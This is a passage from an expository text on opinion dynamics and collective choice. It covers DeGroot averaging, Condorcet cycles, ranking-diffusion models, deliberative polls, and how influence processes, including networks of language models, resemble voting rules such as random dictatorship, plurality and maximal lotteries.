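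In the simulations, connectivity on its own explained 0% of the variation in the final average. This is consistent with DeGroot's model, which links connectivity to how fast agents agree, not to which opinion they agree on. The model predicts a consensus near the initial average, however well connected the network is, if the network is large, no agent dominates, and initial opinions are unrelated to agents' positions in the network.

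The effect of the starting point is stronger evidence against DeGroot's model, which predicts that raising the initial average by 0.1 raises the final average by about 0.1. The same increase had almost no effect for three of the eight models, and for four others it raised the final average by only 0.02 to 0.05. In the populations of 12 real agents, changing the network moved the final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the agents' model moved it by up to 0.82.

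Adding a small bias to DeGroot's rule is enough to produce both findings. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl average as before, but each then adds 0.1 to the result. Averaging over the network still shrinks their disagreement by 40% per round, because adding the same amount to all three opinions leaves the differences unchanged. Meanwhile, the bias raises their common opinion by 0.1 per round, from about 4 to the top of the scale after 60 rounds.

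Real models do not always follow averaging with a shared bias. In Dhayalkar's populations of 12 agents, the gap between the highest and lowest opinions grew in 6% to 26% of rounds, which such averaging cannot produce. Dhayalkar did not test whether the eigenvalue of W predicts how fast these agents agree, so Yazici and colleagues' result may not extend to them.

Committed agents also had less effect on Dhayalkar's simulated populations than averaging would predict. Suppose 10% of a population is committed to an opinion of 0.95 and the rest start at 0.5. If each free agent moves halfway towards one random agent per round, the free agents' average reaches about 0.85 after 30 rounds. In the simulations, raising the committed share from zero to 10% moved the final average by at most 0.15. It mostly prevented agreement. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of runs that reached consensus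 fell from 91% to 17%.

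## Rankings of three or more alternatives

With two alternatives, a single share tells us which one the majority prefers. Three alternatives form three pairs, and the majorities on those pairs can contradict one another. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl have these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | C | A | B |
| Carl | B | C | A |

Ann and Ben prefer A to B, Ann and Carl prefer B to C, and Ben and Carl prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences run in a circle. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785.

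Whichever alternative the group picks, two of its three members prefer the same other alternative. Suppose the group votes on one pair and then votes between the winner and the remaining alternative. If it starts with A against B, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result. The group has no Condorcet winner, which is an alternative that beats each of the others in a pairwise vote and would therefore win in any order.

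### How common cycles are

If three people each pick one of the six possible rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or 5.6%. In larger groups the risk is higher. Raffaelli and Marsili (2005), in *A Statistical Mechanics Model for the Emergence of Consensus*, give the probability that a very large random population avoids a cycle among three alternatives:

3/4 + (3/2π) · arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.912

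If the three majorities were independent coin tosses, six of their eight possible combinations would be consistent, which gives the 3/4. They are not independent, because each individual is consistent. Three rankings put A above B (ABC, ACB and CAB, with the highest-ranked alternative first), and two of these also put A above C. A majority for A over B therefore tends to come with a majority for A over C. This makes cycles less likely, because in a cycle A beats one of the others and loses to the other. The 1/3 in the formula is the correlation between the comparison of A with B and the comparison of A with C.

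With five alternatives, the majority's preferences form a consistent ranking only about 54% of the time. A Condorcet winner exists more often, about 75% of the time, because some cycles involve only the less popular alternatives.

These figures assume that all rankings are equally popular, so every pairwise vote is nearly tied. If some rankings are more popular than others, cycles can be much rarer. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) cites several researchers who argue that cycles seldom occur in practice, though not everyone in the field agrees.

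Cycles cannot occur when the agents' rankings are single-peaked. This means that the alternatives lie on a line, such as low, medium and high spending, and each agent likes them less and less on either side of its favourite. If the order on the line is A, B, C, four of the six possible rankings are single-peaked. The other two put B last.

*Single-Peaked Opinion Updates* (2022) explains that when preferences are single-peaked, the median agent's favourite is a Condorcet winner, or at least loses to no other alternative if the number of agents is even. Suppose B lies between A and C, and 40 of 100 agents have A as their favourite, 25 have B and 35 have C. B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35, although it is the favourite of the fewest agents.

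### Swapping neighbours in a ranking

Mutual influence can create or remove a cycle before anyone votes. In *Pairwise Diffusion of Preference Rankings in Social Networks*, Brill, Elkind and colleagues (2016) study a model in which, at each step, a randomly chosen agent considers two randomly chosen alternatives. The agent swaps them only if they are next to each other in its ranking and more than half of its influencers order them the other way. Swapping adjacent alternatives leaves every other comparison unchanged, so the agent's ranking stays consistent.

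The same restriction can leave an agent stuck. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl all influence Dora, who starts with BAC. Dora influences Ann, but nobody influences Ben or Carl. Ann and Ben prefer A to B, so Dora swaps A and B, which gives her ABC. Ben and Carl prefer C to A, but B now stands between A and C in Dora's ranking. To move C above A, she would first have to swap A with B or B with C, and a majority of her influencers opposes each swap. She therefore keeps A above C against the majority, and nobody else has a reason to change either.

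If Ann revises first, the same four people reach a different result. Ann follows Dora and moves to BAC. Ann and Carl now both prefer B to A, so Dora keeps B first. A and C are still adjacent in her ranking, and Ben and Carl prefer C to A, so Dora moves to BCA, and Ann follows her. Three of the four now hold the ranking BCA. B is the Condorcet winner, whereas three of the four ended up preferring A to B when Dora revised first.

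### When the swapping stops

Farnoud and colleagues proved in 2013 that on a complete network, the process always stops if agents revise one at a time. They also showed that a population with an odd number of agents is certain to end in consensus only if the majority preferences contain no cycle at the start. For example, if Ann, Ben and Carl all influence one another, nobody ever moves. Ben and Carl agree only that C is better than A, but Ann cannot swap A and C because B lies between them in her ranking. Ben and Carl are stuck for the same reason. If agents revise simultaneously, two who disagree may keep swapping, like the married couple who always follow each other.

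In an acyclic network, influence never returns to the agent it came from, and the process stops even if agents revise their rankings simultaneously. Agents without influencers never change. For agents who listen only to them, the majority view among their influencers on each pair of alternatives is therefore fixed. Each swap these agents make removes one disagreement with that majority, so they eventually stop changing. The same argument then applies to agents whose influencers have all stopped, and so on through the network.

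If the agents without influencers all have the same ranking, everyone adopts it. Brill and colleagues prove that if their rankings differ but are all single-peaked on one line, everyone's rankings end up single-peaked on that line, provided that no agent's influencers ever tie. A tie can prevent this. An agent with the ranking ACB and two influencers with the rankings ABC and CBA never changes its ranking, because the influencers tie on every pair. The agent therefore keeps B last, although neither influencer does.

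On a ring, each agent has one influencer, and the process can stop only in consensus. If an agent's ranking differs from its influencer's, the two rankings disagree on at least one pair that is adjacent in the agent's ranking, so the agent can still swap that pair.

Suppose Ben influences Carl, Carl influences Ann, and Ann influences Ben. Ann starts with the ranking ABC, Ben with CAB, and Carl with BCA. Carl sees that Ben prefers C to B, so he moves to CBA. Ann adopts Carl's ranking in three swaps, and Ben then swaps A and B. All three now have CBA, which none of them held at the start. If they had made their swaps in a different order, they could have all ended with any of the other five rankings. With up to three alternatives, people who influence each other in a ring can come to agree on any ranking that does not reverse a preference between two alternatives that they all shared at the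 start.

The same three people are therefore stuck in a cycle when everyone influences everyone, but can agree when each listens to only one other. If agents on a ring revise one at a time in random order, they reach consensus with probability 1, although an unlucky sequence of revisions could delay it indefinitely. For example, a single dissenter's preference could keep moving around the ring if each agent gives it up just after the next adopts it.

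For other networks with three or more alternatives, Brill and colleagues prove that random one-at-a-time revision eventually stops if each agent's influencers always have a consistent majority ranking. They leave open whether it also stops without this condition.

### Conformity over whole rankings

Agents who swap pairs give no lasting weight to what they privately prefer. Raffaelli and Marsili instead extend the trade-off between private preference and social pressure from two alternatives to rankings. Each agent has a private ranking and votes according to a ranking that may differ from it. For each pair, let d be 1 if the agent privately prefers the first alternative and −1 if it prefers the second. Let v be the same for its vote, and let m be the average of v over the population, which is the first alternative's lead. The agent's utility is

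u = Σ [(1 − ε) · d · v + ε · m · v]

where the sum runs over all pairs and ε, between 0 and 1, is the weight on conformity.

Suppose an agent privately has ABC while everyone else votes CBA. Voting ABC gives it 3(1 − ε) − 3ε = 3 − 6ε, and voting CBA gives it 6ε − 3, so it joins the others if ε is above 1/2. Agents who disagree with the others less have even more reason to join, so any shared ranking is stable when ε is above 1/2. But honest voting is also stable if private rankings are random, because the leads are then close to zero and agents gain almost nothing by conforming.

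To find out which outcome prevails, Raffaelli and Marsili let agents choose each ranking with probability proportional to e^(βu), where β again measures how strongly agents respond to utility u. If β is high enough, increasing ε moves the population from near ties on every pair of alternatives to a state where most agents favour the same ranking, which guarantees that the majority is consistent. For very high β, this transition occurs at ε = 2/3 for any number of alternatives. When ε is between 1/2 and 2/3, a shared ranking is stable once it exists, but honest voting prevails in the long run.

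At lower β, a shared ranking emerges more easily when there are more alternatives. To see why, let ε = 1, so that agents care only about conformity, and suppose that A has a small lead m over each of the other S − 1 alternatives. Agents respond to A's lead over B, which by itself would produce a new lead of βm. They also respond to A's lead over C, and an agent that moves A above C becomes more likely to have A above B too, with the same correlation of 1/3 as before. There are S − 2 such indirect effects, so A's new lead over B is

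βm · [1 + (S − 2)/3] = βm · (S + 1)/3

The lead grows if β is above 3/(S + 1). This threshold is 1 for two alternatives, 0.75 for three and 0.5 for five.

In a random population without influence, additional alternatives make a consistent majority less likely. With ε = 0.8 and β = 0.45, the probability also falls at first, but it rises again as the number of alternatives approaches the point where a shared ranking emerges, and it is 1 beyond that point.

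This advantage depends on summing utility over pairs, which makes a longer ranking matter more to an agent in total. If we divided the utility by the number of pairs, more alternatives would make a shared ranking harder to reach, because the critical β would rise from 1 with two alternatives to 2.25 with three and 5 with five.

### Agents who need not be consistent

Raffaelli and Marsili also let agents vote on each pair separately, so an agent with a consistent private ranking can vote for A over B, B over C and C over A. The indirect effects then disappear, because an agent that moves A above C is no more likely to move A above B. The critical β at ε = 1 stays at 1 for any number of alternatives.

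Conformity can even lead the whole population to agree on a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three alternatives form three pairs, which allow eight combinations of votes, and two of those combinations are cycles. With five alternatives, only 120 of the 1,024 combinations are consistent rankings.

When influence is too weak to produce agreement, the chance of a consistent majority can also be much lower than it would be without interaction. Much of this drop comes from randomness. With three alternatives, the chance is 0.91 for consistent voters. At β = 0.45, the formulas give 0.78 with no conformity and 0.75 with ε = 0.8. Random errors on separate pairs weaken the correlation that usually prevents cycles. The voting method may therefore matter, because a ballot that asks for a full ranking forces each voter to be consistent, while a series of separate votes does not.

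### Listening to similar rankings

Agents may also listen only to those who broadly agree with them, as in models of bounded confidence. In *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model of preference aggregation*, Columbu, De Martino and Giansanti (2007) measure the distance between two rankings as the proportion of pairs of alternatives that they order differently. An agent revising its ranking considers everyone within a distance R, including itself. If the majority preferences of this group form a consistent ranking, the agent adopts it. Otherwise it keeps its own.

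In a simulation of 1,001 agents with random rankings of five alternatives, the chance of a consistent majority in the whole population stayed near 0.54 for small R. It rose abruptly once R exceeded 0.6, reached 0.9 at R = 0.8, then fell back to 0.54 at R = 1.

At R = 1, every agent considers the whole population. If the majority is consistent, agents adopt its ranking one after another until they reach consensus. If it is inconsistent, no agent changes its ranking, so influence cannot remove a cycle.

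At R = 0.8, an agent ignores only the five rankings, out of 120, that reverse nine or ten of its ten pairs. This small exclusion probably helps because agents with different rankings see slightly different majorities. Some of these majorities are consistent, and the agents who adopt them break the near ties that sustained the cycle. In the simulations, many rankings disappeared at this range and a large group formed around one ranking.

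The best range gave no improvement with four alternatives, and the improvement grew as the number of alternatives rose beyond five. Columbu and colleagues have not derived these results mathematically, and they warn that a different measure of distance might change the results.

### Rankings that never settle

Agents who average points, as in the model that Boudourides studies, can escape a cycle immediately. If Ann, Ben and Carl weight all three rankings equally, they agree because they all become indifferent among the alternatives.

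If they influence one another in a ring instead, the majority cycle can last forever. Suppose each person gives all the weight to one other person and adopts that person's ranking at the same moment as the others do. The three rankings then pass round the ring and return to their original owners every three rounds. Each ranking always has one supporter, so the majority cycle remains. A condition that Boudourides derives implies that the rotation continues even if each person gives as much as a quarter of the weight to others.

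Boudourides concentrates on agents who change their rankings in small steps, by creating or breaking a tie between neighbouring alternatives. Endless rotation is still possible. In one example, four agents on a ring start with these rankings:

- A over B over C
- A and B tied, both over C
- all three tied
- A over B and C, which are tied

Each ranking is one step from the next, and the last is one step from the first, so every agent can adopt its influencer's ranking in each round. The pattern repeats after four rounds. This version is more fragile, because even a slight weight on another agent's ranking can break a tie.

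Opposed committed agents can keep two ordinary agents swapping choices between two alternatives, and they can do the same with three if agents change their whole ranking at once. Suppose Ann starts with ABC and Ben with CBA. Each gives a weight of 0.8 to the other and 0.2 to an agent committed to his or her own starting ranking. With two points for first place and one for second, Ann's weighted averages are 0.4 for A, 1 for B and 1.6 for C, so she moves to CBA, while Ben moves to ABC. Ann now sees only ABC and Ben sees only CBA, so both switch back. This cycle repeats forever, so each spends half the time with the ranking that the other's committed influencer wants.

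Boudourides proves this result only for two alternatives. If agents in that version must move through a tie, they alternate between opposite preferences and shared indifference. All these oscillations occur only when agents revise their preferences simultaneously. Boudourides expects preferences usually to settle when agents revise one at a time, but has no general proof.

Averaging points preserves single-peaked preferences over three alternatives. If B is in the middle of the line, every single-peaked ranking gives it at least as many points as the average of A's and C's points. The weighted averages have the same property, so B cannot end up alone in last place. Influence of this kind therefore cannot create a cycle among agents whose preferences are single-peaked on the same line.

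### Does discussion give rankings a common structure?

Real groups seldom start with perfectly single-peaked preferences, but discussion may move them closer to single-peakedness. People who discuss energy policy, for example, may come to see the alternatives as lying on a line from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive, even if they still prefer different points on it. Political theorists call this shared view of what is in dispute "meta-agreement".

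List and colleagues tested the idea with data from nine Deliberative Polls. In such a poll, the organisers interview a random sample of people and send them balanced briefing materials. The participants then spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts, before answering the same questions again.

The measure of structure is the largest proportion of participants whose rankings are single-peaked on the same line. It is 1 if everyone's rankings fit one line. For Ann, Ben and Carl it is 2/3, the lowest possible value for strict rankings of three alternatives. Across thirteen issues, the measure rose by an average of 0.101.

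| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average change in the proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | 3 | +0.116 |
| High | 3 | −0.006 |

The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, came when residents of greater New Haven discussed whether their towns should share property-tax revenue. On issues that already had much public attention, people had probably discussed the alternatives before, so the weekend's discussions could change less.

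The probability that two randomly chosen participants had the same first choice fell by 0.046 on average and rose on only four of the thirteen issues, so people did not simply converge on the same favourite. Shares could also change greatly without preferences becoming more single-peaked. In a poll on whether Australia should become a republic, the share whose first choice was a president appointed by parliament rose from 21% to 64%, while the proportion with single-peaked preferences fell from 0.828 to 0.776.

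Participants who knew more at the end showed larger gains in structure, 0.147 on average compared with 0.052 for the rest. List and colleagues take this as a sign that people learned about the issue and did not just copy the positions of politicians they liked. The comparison is only suggestive, because well-informed participants may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to what they learned.

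In these polls, all thirteen issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after discussion, and the winner changed on eight of them. More structure generally makes cycles less likely, but these polls do not show discussion removing one, because there was no cycle at the top to begin with.

It is also unclear how much of the change came from participants influencing one another. Everyone received the same briefing and heard the same experts, which could have given them a common way of seeing the issue. In New Haven, half the participants discussed revenue sharing first and the other half started with the local airport. Each half's rankings on revenue sharing became more structured mainly during the period when it discussed that issue, so the briefing alone probably doesn't explain the change. But that period included both small-group discussions and sessions with experts, and the experiment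 could not separate their effects.

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021) simulates discussion among agents who announce their rankings in turn. After each announcement, the listeners move to a ranking that balances their own against the speaker's. Discussion usually brought rankings closer to a version of single-peakedness that allows ties. But when agents strongly favoured their own opinions, it tended to create cycles instead of removing them.

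The order of speaking strongly affects the outcome in such a model. Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, measured how often a speaker's original ranking was at least as close to the group's final ranking as anyone else's. In large groups, the first speaker's was in 35% to 37% of runs, compared with about 8% for ordinary later speakers. Agents whose opinions carried the most weight had a clear advantage in small groups, but in large groups they had one only if they also spoke first.

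Gains in structure often accompanied this advantage for early speakers. Some of the added structure may therefore come from people moving towards the ranking of whoever spoke first, rather than from a better understanding of the issue. In the Deliberative Polls, participants' first choices became more varied on average, so they cannot all have moved towards one ranking, but each small group might still have moved towards a different speaker's ranking.

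Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, objects that the agents in Rafiee Rad and Roy's model exchange only rankings, so they never discuss how to understand the issue. In Sahrani's own model, agents use DeGroot averaging to update both what they want on each policy and where they think each candidate stands. Discussion in this model reduced cycles and brought rankings closer to single-peakedness. Sahrani checked the averaging of policy views against data from America in One Room, a deliberative experiment with American voters, and the model reproduced some of the observed changes. Giving more weight to better-informed speakers fitted the data less well than a rule based on what Sahrani calls "ego", so the people who know most about an issue may not shape how a group sees it.

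## Which voting rule an influence process resembles

When preferences conflict and no answer is correct, a group can still agree on an alternative that most of its members dislike. An influence process, like a voting rule, turns preferences into a result or into probabilities of different results, although nobody wrote its rule down. If we can match the process to a known voting rule, we can work out whose preferences count and how much.

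The rules can give very different results. Suppose that 40 of 100 agents rank A over B over C, 35 rank C over B over A, and 25 rank B over C over A. A has the most first choices, but 60 agents put it last. B is the Condorcet winner, as in the earlier example with the same first choices.

### Copying and random dictatorship

Random dictatorship draws one voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite. Random copying on a complete network is slower but gives each alternative the same chance of winning, because each agent is equally likely to be the source of the choice that everyone ends up sharing. If agents start with their favourites, A wins with probability 0.40, C with 0.35 and B with 0.25.

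The theory of such rules goes back to Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977). With three or more alternatives, random dictatorships are the only rules under which no voter can gain by misreporting a ranking and no alternative can win if every voter prefers the same other alternative to it.

Copying has the first of these properties only in part. An agent cannot gain by starting with something other than its favourite, because its starting choice matters only if that agent turns out to be the source. But it can gain by refusing to copy, because its favourite is then certain to win if all the others keep copying.

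The match also requires a network that gives every agent the same chance of being the source. In general, according to *Voter Model Meets Rumour Spreading* (2025), an alternative's win probability is the sum of its initial supporters' long-run influence. If agents' influence is unequal, the process is still a random dictatorship, but some agents are more likely to be the dictator. Agents must also treat the alternatives alike. In simulations reported in *Winning Opinion in the Voter Model* (2024), agents consulted different neighbours depending on their current choice, and when they had few neighbours, the same alternative always won.

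The match with dictatorship holds only once the population reaches consensus. In a large population that can take centuries, and the shares drift only slowly from their initial values, so the early result looks more like proportional representation.

### Following the majority

If everyone sees everyone's choice between two alternatives and adopts the majority's, one round of influence gives the same result as a majority vote. When agents see only a sample, how closely the result matches a majority vote depends on the sample's size. In *Nearly-Optimal Time-Sample Trade-off in Consensus Dynamics*, D'Amore, Rybicki and colleagues (2026) study agents who each look at h random others and adopt the most common choice, breaking ties at random.

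A sample of two favors the leader no more than a sample of one does. If a share x chooses A, both sampled agents choose A with probability x², and they split with probability 2x(1 − x), in which case A wins half the time. A therefore wins with probability x² + x(1 − x) = x, the same as under random copying. With a sample of three or more, the initial leader wins with high probability if its lead is large enough. For a sample of three, the proof requires a lead of order √(ln N/N), where N is the number of agents.

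A much smaller lead can be enough if people see many others. *Reaching a Consensus on Random Networks* (2019) considers networks in which every pair of people is linked with the same probability, and each day everyone adopts the majority view among their neighbours. The lead needed to win with a given probability does not grow with the population.

Suppose a million people split almost evenly, with A ahead by 12, a lead small enough that counting errors could hide it in a real ballot. Each pair of people is linked with probability one half, so a typical person has about 500,000 neighbours and sees a majority for A with probability 0.505. After one day, A's lead therefore averages about 9,600, while chance typically shifts it by only about 1,000.

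The match with majority rule is weaker in networks with tight clusters, where the clans described earlier can keep their preferences despite influence from the rest of the network. The match also fails if conformity outweighs private preference. In Raffaelli and Marsili's model, any ranking that everyone already votes for is then stable, even if most agents privately prefer another.

With three alternatives, following the most common choice resembles plurality rule, under which the alternative with the most first choices wins. Suppose the 100 agents represent a very large population with the same proportions. If everyone follows the most common choice in a sample of three, after one round A's share rises from 40% to about 42%, C's stays at about 35%, and B's falls from 25% to about 23%. A eventually wins, although 60% of the population ranks it last and it would lose a two-way vote against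 either of the others.

### Averaging and weighted sums

Agents may influence each other's valuations instead of copying each other's choices. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl each give every alternative a utility, then repeatedly average their utilities with the weights they used in DeGroot's model. Their long-run influence was 0.65, 0.2 and 0.15, so they all end up valuing each alternative at 0.65 times Ann's initial utility plus 0.2 times Ben's plus 0.15 times Carl's. If they then choose the alternative with the highest sum, they are using weighted utilitarianism.

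Say Ann values A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, while Ben and Carl each value A at 0.2 and B at 0.8. The weighted sums are 0.46 for A and 0.54 for B, so B wins. If Ann reported her values as 6 and 4 on a scale ten times as long, the weighted sums would be 3.97 and 2.88, and A would win, although nobody's ranking had changed.

The match therefore requires a common scale. Argenziano and Gilboa, in *Perception-theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, note that comparisons between people are meaningless if utility represents only the order of a person's preferences. They propose the smallest difference a person can notice as a common unit. A simpler convention, used in *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026), makes each person's utilities add up to 1. But this gives everyone the same total, even if the decision matters far more to some people than to others.

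Weighted sums can also arise because people care about each other. Salehi-Abari and Larson (2019), in *Empathetic Decision Making in Social Networks*, study agents whose utility depends partly on their neighbours' satisfaction. They show that maximising total utility amounts to maximising a weighted sum of the agents' own preferences. The weights depend on the network, and an agent whom many others care about gets more weight. However, the agents' own preferences don't change in this model, so the weights don't reflect persuasion.

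### Maximal lotteries

Random dictatorship and plurality rule don't always choose the Condorcet winner, and there may be no Condorcet winner if majority preferences form a cycle. A maximal lottery handles both cases. It assigns probabilities to the alternatives so that, if we draw one and compare it with any fixed rival, a random voter is at least as likely to prefer the drawn alternative as the rival.

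If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets probability 1. For a cycle, the probabilities follow from the definition. Suppose two thirds of voters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, and let a, b and c be the lottery's probabilities. A beats B and loses to C by the same margin, so A beats the lottery unless c is at least b. Similarly, B beats the lottery unless a is at least c, and C beats it unless b is at least a. All three conditions hold only if each probability is 1/3.

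Random dictatorship also gives thirds if each alternative is the favourite of a third of the voters, but the two rules usually differ. Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, give an example with 900 voters, of whom 375 rank the alternatives ABCD, 300 rank them CABD and 225 rank them DBCA. A beats B by 450 votes, B beats C by 300, and C beats A by 150, while D loses to each of them by 450.

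| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 42% | 0% | 33% | 25% |
| Maximal lottery | 33% | 17% | 50% | 0% |

In a three-way cycle, an alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C has the highest probability because A's margin over B is the largest. B has a positive probability even though it is nobody's favourite, while D has none because it loses to every other alternative.

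### The urn process

Brandl and Brandt show that a population can approach a maximal lottery without anyone computing it. An urn contains many balls, each labelled with an alternative. In each round, a random voter draws two balls, relabels the one whose alternative she likes less to match the other, and returns both to the urn. With a small probability r, someone instead draws a single ball and gives it a random label.

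Let p_i be the fraction of balls labelled i, and let m_i be the average margin by which voters prefer i to a ball drawn from the urn. With d alternatives and many balls, the mean equation is

dp_i/dt = 2(1 − r) · p_i · m_i + r · (1/d − p_i)

Without random relabelling, this is a replicator equation in which an alternative's payoff is its average margin. If the fractions form a maximal lottery, every alternative still in use has an average margin of zero, so none of them gains or loses.

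In the symmetric cycle, random relabelling moves the urn toward the lottery. Without it, the mean equation keeps the product of the three fractions constant, so the fractions circle around 1/3 and never reach it. Relabelling increases this product whenever the fractions are unequal, which makes them spiral inward. Brandl and Brandt's general proof uses a similar quantity, the relative entropy, which measures how far the urn is from its resting point and falls over time.

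Random relabelling is also necessary because an urn with finitely many balls would otherwise lose all but one label by chance. If r is small and the urn is large enough for that r, the urn's contents stay close to a maximal lottery nearly all the time. If r is too small for the size of the urn, one label takes over for long periods.

When there is a Condorcet winner, its label can quickly spread to most of the balls in the urn. In a simulation with 50 balls and 900 voters, at least 45 balls carried the winner's label in all but three rounds from round 177 onwards. By round 177, only 160 voters had compared any alternatives.

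If nobody relabels any balls and the urn keeps equal numbers of each label, the winners of the comparisons follow the proportional Borda rule instead. This rule gives each alternative a probability that rises with its average margin over the others. The table compares the rules for the electorate of 40, 35 and 25, assuming a large population where agents follow samples.

| Process | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
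| Copying one random agent | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Following the most common choice among three | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | nearly 0% |
| Urn with fixed contents | 29% | 32% | 39% |
| Urn with relabelling | nearly 0% | nearly 0% | nearly 100% |

Brandl and Brandt suggest that their process can also describe opinions. The balls become agents who meet in pairs, and one persuades the other with a probability that depends on their two opinions. The probability for any two opinions must be the same in every meeting, as though a random member of the public decided each argument. If agents decided by their own rankings, all 100 would keep their favourites. The process therefore best describes groups whose members can be persuaded of any alternative.

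### Counting strength or only comparisons

Small changes to how agents revise their preferences can change the voting rule as well as the result. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, studies agents such as language models that each learn from their own preference data while observing one another. Each agent holds a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. In every round, its new probability for a response is proportional to

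(probability under the reference) × e^(quality/τ)

The reference is a distribution that the agent tries to stay close to. A response's quality is how often it beats a response drawn from another distribution, the challenger. A more cautious agent has a higher temperature τ and stays closer to its reference. The reference and the challenger can each be fixed or come from the current distributions of the agents that the agent observes, which gives four processes.

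| Reference | Challenger | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| fixed | fixed | agents ignore one another and keep their own preferences |
| fixed | from neighbours | agents influence one another but generally still disagree |
| from neighbours | fixed | agents agree on the response with the highest weighted sum of rewards |
| from neighbours | from neighbours | averaged over time, the group approximates a maximal lottery |

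Vojnović compares them on a group of three agents. A central agent has a long-run influence of 2/8, and each of the other two has 3/8. The central agent's rewards for three responses are 6, 0 and 0.3, while each of the others has rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5. All three agents have the same temperature.

Suppose the reference comes from neighbours and the rewards serve as quality. In every round, each agent then adds its rewards, divided by τ, to the logarithms of its probabilities and averages these logarithms with its neighbours'. The central agent contributes 2/8 × 6 = 1.5 in favour of the first response over the second, and the others contribute 6/8 × 1 = 0.75 in favour of the second. The difference is 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, so with τ = 1 the group's odds of the first response over the second grow by a factor of e^0.75, or about 2.1, per round, and everyone ends up choosing the first. Economists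 call such a rule cardinal because it uses the strength of preferences.

If the challenger also comes from neighbours, only the probability of winning a comparison matters, a rule Vojnović calls ordinal. The central agent is almost certain to prefer the first response to the second, but a probability can exceed an even chance by at most 0.5, so this agent contributes about 2/8 × 0.5 = 0.125 in favour of the first. The other two agents prefer the second with probability 0.73, which is 0.23 above an even chance, so together they contribute about 6/8 × 0.23 = 0.17 in its favour. The group therefore settles on the second response.

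The first response wins only because the rewards are not rescaled. In Vojnović's basic model, quality is always a probability of winning, even when the challenger is fixed. If those probabilities replace the rewards, the second response wins against any fixed challenger. It also wins if each agent's rewards are scaled to add up to 1, with a weighted sum of 0.50 against 0.24 for the first. In this example, the scale therefore matters as much as the choice of challenger.

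### How much each agent counts

When references come from neighbours, an agent's weight is its long-run influence divided by its temperature. An agent with few observers can therefore count as much as one with many if its temperature is low enough. In the cardinal version of the example, the second response wins if the central agent's temperature is raised above 2 while the others stay at 1.

An agent's position in the network can give it a large influence even in a very large group. Suppose many agents each give a hub an influence weight of *a*, and the hub gives them a total weight of *b*. The hub's long-run influence is *a*/(*a* + *b*), however many other agents there are. If *a* is twice *b*, the hub has two thirds of the influence. If the hub learns from faulty data, the error shifts the whole group's opinions.

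Counting only comparisons limits what an agent can gain by exaggerating its rewards but doesn't eliminate the gain. With equal temperatures, a hub with two thirds of the influence can outweigh all the other agents, even if they oppose it with certainty, when it prefers its own response with a probability above 0.75.

Suppose instead that the central agent first settles on its own preference and then ignores the others, who each still give it a weight of 0.2. Under the cardinal rule, each of the other agents adds its own rewards in every round, so its own preference is counted 1/0.2 = 5 times. With τ = 1, the log odds of the first response over the second are 6 − 5 = 1, so these agents choose the first with probability 0.71 and the second with 0.26.

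Vojnović tested the cardinal rule with three copies of a small language model. Each learned from people's ratings to favour a different quality in written answers (helpfulness, complexity or verbosity). The helpfulness model was the hub and had the largest weight, because of its low temperature in the first version and the attention it received in the second. Where the weighted and unweighted sums predicted different responses, the group favoured the weighted sum's prediction after 25 rounds on 94% of prompts in the first version and 93% in the second.

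This is good evidence that the weights matter even when models only approximate the equations. But the models chose between two fixed responses, so the experiment couldn't produce a cycle. Vojnović also put the ratings on a common scale beforehand, which removed the problem of exaggerated rewards.

### Can an unchosen rule be fair?

An influence process may match a respectable voting rule without being fair. People often accept losing an election because they agreed to the rule beforehand and knew how their votes would count. The members of a network never agreed to give a hub two thirds of the influence, and may not know that it has so much.

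One reply is that a designer can compute the implied weights and change them. In Vojnović's model, the weights depend only on who listens to whom and on the temperatures, so the designer can compute them before the agents start, without knowing their preferences. In the group of three, the central agent gives the others a total weight of 0.6. Reducing this to 0.4 gives all three agents the same influence.

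Even with equal influence, the response that most agents prefer may lose. In the version that counts only comparisons, the central agent now contributes 0.17 in favour of the first response, and the other two together contribute 0.15 in favour of the second. The first response therefore wins the weighted comparison, although it would lose by two to one under one person, one vote. This happens because the rule that Vojnović calls ordinal still gives more weight to an agent that is nearly certain of its preference than to one with a mild preference. Designers therefore have to decide what the weights should apply to, as well as how large they should be.

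The reply works best for systems that someone designs, such as a group of language models or Brandl and Brandt's urn, which gives every voter the same chance of making each comparison. Among friends or colleagues, we can only estimate the weights, and we cannot make people listen to each other equally. Computing the weights also doesn't supply the missing consent. But once the people who run a system know its weights and can change them, they can be asked to justify leaving them as they are.

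## Whether influence leads a group to the better alternative

Members of some groups want the same thing and disagree only about which alternative provides it. Jurors all want the correct verdict, and all the bees in a swarm need a good nest. For such groups, we can ask how often influence leads the group to the better alternative, which is A in this section.

### Independent votes

Condorcet published an early answer in 1785, now known as the jury theorem. Suppose each voter chooses A, the better alternative, with probability p, independently of the others. If p is above 1/2, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches 1. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 75% of the time with 11 voters and 98% with 101.

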